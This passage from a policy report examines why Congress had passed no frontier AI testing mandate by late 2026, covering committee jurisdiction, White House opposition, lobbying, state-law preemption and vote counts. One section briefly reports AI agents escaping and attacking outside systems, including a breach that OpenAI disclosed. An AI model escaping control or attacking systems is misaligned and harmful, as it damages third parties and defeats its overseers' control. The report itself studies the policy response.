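There is less evidence that a dispute between rival committees stopped a bill. Two House committees received the FRONTIER Act, and neither acted on it. The rivalry is clearer in the plans for next year. Some Democrats want a select committee, a temporary panel that a chamber sets up for one subject. It could hold hearings on AI as a whole, but the existing committees would still have to mark up any bill unless the chamber gave the new panel power over legislation.

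Sen. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a select committee in November while withholding his endorsement in the Senate Democrats' leadership race. Schumer's challenger, Sen. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, supported a joint committee of both chambers. Sen. Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see specifics. Cruz told reporters the idea "makes no sense". Schumer won the race on December 1 and has not taken a position, according to Lau and colleagues.

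In the House, Lieu privately pitched a bipartisan select committee to Democratic leaders, Solender reported in September. Rep. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined to rule one out, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against the idea to protect their jurisdictions. Lofgren, who is in line to chair the Science Committee and names AI as a priority in FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*, could lose jurisdiction to a select committee.

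### The White House preference for voluntary agreements

The Trump administration has opposed mandatory rules in the states as well as in Congress. On February 12, 2026, a White House office wrote to a Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill in the state. The bill, sponsored by Republican Rep. Doug Fiefia, would have required safety plans and incident reports. It cleared a state House committee without dissent and then died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

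Trump has not had to veto a testing mandate because none has reached him. His opposition works through Republican leaders, who decide which bills get a vote. Speaker Johnson told CNN in September that Congress should "not smother American innovation" with burdensome rules, two days before Hawley and Blumenthal's request for a vote became public.

Trump's opposition can explain much of why no mandate passed in 2025 and 2026, but not why none passed earlier. Biden's administration asked Congress for AI legislation after his 2023 executive order, when Democrats controlled the Senate, and no mandate passed then either. Republicans have not all followed Trump, and Obernolte, Moran, Lawler and Hawley all sponsored bills with binding requirements while he was president.

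After Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, senior White House officials considered mandatory licensing modeled on the Food and Drug Administration, according to Bullock. But the June executive order ruled out any such requirement.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Leading the Future, a super PAC (a type of committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections), started in August 2025 with backing from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. After the November election, more than 50 advocacy groups wrote to Schumer and Jeffries accusing it of spending millions to derail oversight. They asked the leaders to give chairmanships only to members who refuse money from tech super PACs, according to Bolden, in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action,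 which supports candidates who favor AI rules.

There have been no votes on a testing mandate to compare with these donations. Industry does not always get what it asks for, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google endorsed H.R. 9497 and Congress let it die. Safety groups lobby against bills too. In the week that Trahan released her June draft, Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

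Lobbying's influence is hardest to measure when leaders choose not to schedule a bill. A call to a committee chair leaves no public record, so the lack of proof is not strong evidence that lobbying didn't matter. The public record does show that industry has pressed much harder to limit state laws than to stop any one federal testing bill.

### The September talks on who runs the tests

The most serious Senate negotiation lasted only a few weeks. On September 10, senators from both parties expected to introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week, according to *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026). The draft would have let a company go to federal court if the government blocked its model.

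The negotiators disagreed over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz said the talks were about catastrophic biological or nuclear risks, a shorter list than in most of the House bills.

Senate talks on an AI safety bill had stalled by September 29. Cruz and Klobuchar both ruled out committee action before the election, as Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement on that bill". The draft would also have overridden state AI laws, so it is hard to tell whether that provision or the testing requirement was the bigger obstacle.

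Disagreement over tests is a good explanation for why no mandate passed in September 2026, but it explains little about earlier years, because no mandate for frontier models had got far enough for senators to bargain over its details. The voluntary bills avoided this disagreement by leaving the details to NIST.

### The fight over state laws

The two main ways a federal law can treat state rules are to set a ceiling, which bars states from asking more of companies, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. Suppose Congress requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a state later demands reports within 24. A ceiling would void the state's rule, while a floor would leave it in force, so developers it covers would have to report within 24 hours.

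Industry argues for a federal ceiling on state AI rules because following many different laws is costly. State lawmakers introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions.

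The patchwork is smaller for frontier models than it appears from those numbers. Bullock finds the transparency rules in the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws substantially identical. On December 1, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave as his example of conflicting rules online safety laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data needed to make them (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

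In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a budget bill. This was the best chance preemption has had, because a budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, since Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it only after a compromise collapsed.

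Supporters of limiting state AI laws then tried to do so without Congress. Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on December 11, 2025, created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband program. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

The Federal Trade Commission followed on July 1 with a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a federal regulatory scheme would override a state law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act wherever the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its act in May with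 a weaker one based on notices to consumers. By then xAI and the Justice Department had both sued, but no court had ruled.

The June 2026 discussion draft from Obernolte and Trahan offered Democrats licensed auditors and federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year ban on states enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the national version, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

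Bullock thought a court would read the phrase more broadly than that, because it appears in no earlier preemption law. He considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought its preemption clause made it harmful on balance. He believed most safety groups would have dropped their opposition if the draft had canceled only the state rules it replaced.

The draft's preemption of state AI laws drew wide opposition. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called preemption a "generational mistake". On June 16, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the freeze. Industry and labor groups also objected to the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Lieu, a co-chair of the House Democrats' AI commission, has since ruled out any bill that would bar states from setting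 stricter standards than the federal ones.

The July bill, the FRONTIER Act, narrowed the preemption clause and dropped its three-year limit. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, protect minors, and regulate businesses that use AI.

Trahan's November 19 summary changes the clause to a floor, which would let states set stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu is drafting a testing and auditing bill that would also set a floor. Someone would still have to decide which law is stricter. If a state required incident reports within 24 hours but only after 100 deaths, while federal law allowed 72 hours but required reports after 50, each would be stricter in one respect. Without published text, it is unclear whether a court, the Commerce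 Department or someone else would decide.

The change may also lose Trahan her Republican partner, Obernolte, though she may go ahead without him. He had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and preemption was much of what he gained from the June deal.

Preemption of state laws is the best-supported explanation for the trouble the bipartisan bills met in 2026. The Obernolte–Trahan proposals and the Senate draft both included it, which gave safety groups that favor mandatory testing a reason to oppose them. It is not the whole explanation, because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does not override state laws and also stalled.

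### What changed in 2026

Mythos influenced some members before any AI agent had escaped. Trahan wrote that the model's hacking ability persuaded her to back a bill with Obernolte. That summer, AI agents attacked outside systems. Lieu and Moran introduced the Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. In September, Jeffries called on lawmakers to "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026).

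Crises sometimes lead to laws. Solender points to the Congress that followed the pandemic and the January 6 attack, which passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns. But President Biden supported all three, while the president in 2026 dismissed the danger. That year's incidents led to bills, letters and a negotiation, but no testing mandate.

Some senators tried a narrower approach. Sen. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to ask the Senate on September 16 to pass by unanimous consent a bill requiring a kill switch that companies, not the government, would control. A single objection can block such a request, and the bill has not become law. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and unlikely after it, according to *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

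Democrats won control of both chambers in the election, starting January 3, 2027. In one exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, Crowell & Moring reports. The question combined AI with data centers, and voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. Many of those 56 percent may have been thinking about electricity bills, so the poll is weak evidence of demand for model testing.

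*Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Reps. George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus on November 19 with 26 members, seven of them Republicans. The caucus plans to refine and endorse bills and to brief members quickly after an incident. As an informal group, it cannot mark up legislation or send it to the floor.

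### The defense bill and the AI laws that did pass

The annual defense authorization bill is the best vehicle left in this Congress for a testing mandate, but the AI provisions under discussion for it are limits on chip exports to China, which both Johnson and Jeffries support. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that the bill's passage is uncertain because of disputes over total spending and possible new military action against Iran. Cruz said in September that a markup of the Senate safety bill would have to wait until after the election. By November he was speaking of common ground on catastrophic risk "in the next Congress".

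Congress has passed AI laws when they had a narrower purpose or were attached to a larger bill. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent, and requires websites to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Cruz and Klobuchar sponsored it, the House passed it 409 to 2, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Victims of such images could testify, and the law did not require anyone to judge how dangerous a model might become.

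The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 became law as part of that year's defense bill and coordinated federal AI research. The AI Training Act of 2022 set up courses for federal employees who buy technology. Neither law imposed duties on AI developers.

The two senators who could not agree on frontier testing in 2026 had passed a law regulating websites the year before, with White House support. This suggests that party rivalry and the Senate's 60-vote rule are not enough by themselves to stop an AI bill. The voluntary institute bills had wide support, but there was no crisis to add urgency, nobody prominent in the White House championed them, and in the end they were not included in a defense bill.

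### The votes available from January

Even if Democrats stay united, they will need four Republican senators to end debate on a testing bill. Overriding a veto would take 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators if every member votes. If all seven Republicans in the new caucus return and vote to override, supporters would still be 24 votes short in the House.

Budget bills can avoid the 60-vote rule, but Senate rules generally keep out provisions whose effect on the budget is only incidental, which would probably include a testing requirement. The president could also veto a budget bill.

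Disagreement over preempting state AI laws makes a testing mandate harder to pass. A bill that barred states from setting stricter rules would be the easiest for Trump to sign, because his administration has sought preemption since 2025, but it could lose the support of Lieu, the new chair of the House Democratic Caucus, and many of his colleagues. A bill that allowed stricter state rules would keep Democrats united but give Trump another reason for a veto. A compromise might preempt only the state rules that the federal law replaces, and only once federal testing had begun.

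Sponsors could also attach a mandate to a bill that many Republicans want. The National AI Initiative Act became law this way, as part of a defense bill that Trump vetoed in December 2020 over provisions unrelated to AI. Congress overrode the veto. But members had voted for military pay and weapons programs, and a contested AI mandate could reduce support for a defense bill.

Democrats will not need Trump's signature to investigate. Committee chairs will have subpoena power from January, and *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists dozens of inquiries that members have promised into technology companies and the agencies that deal with them. A committee could demand a developer's existing test results and question its engineers under oath, but it could not order the developer to run a new test or delay a release.
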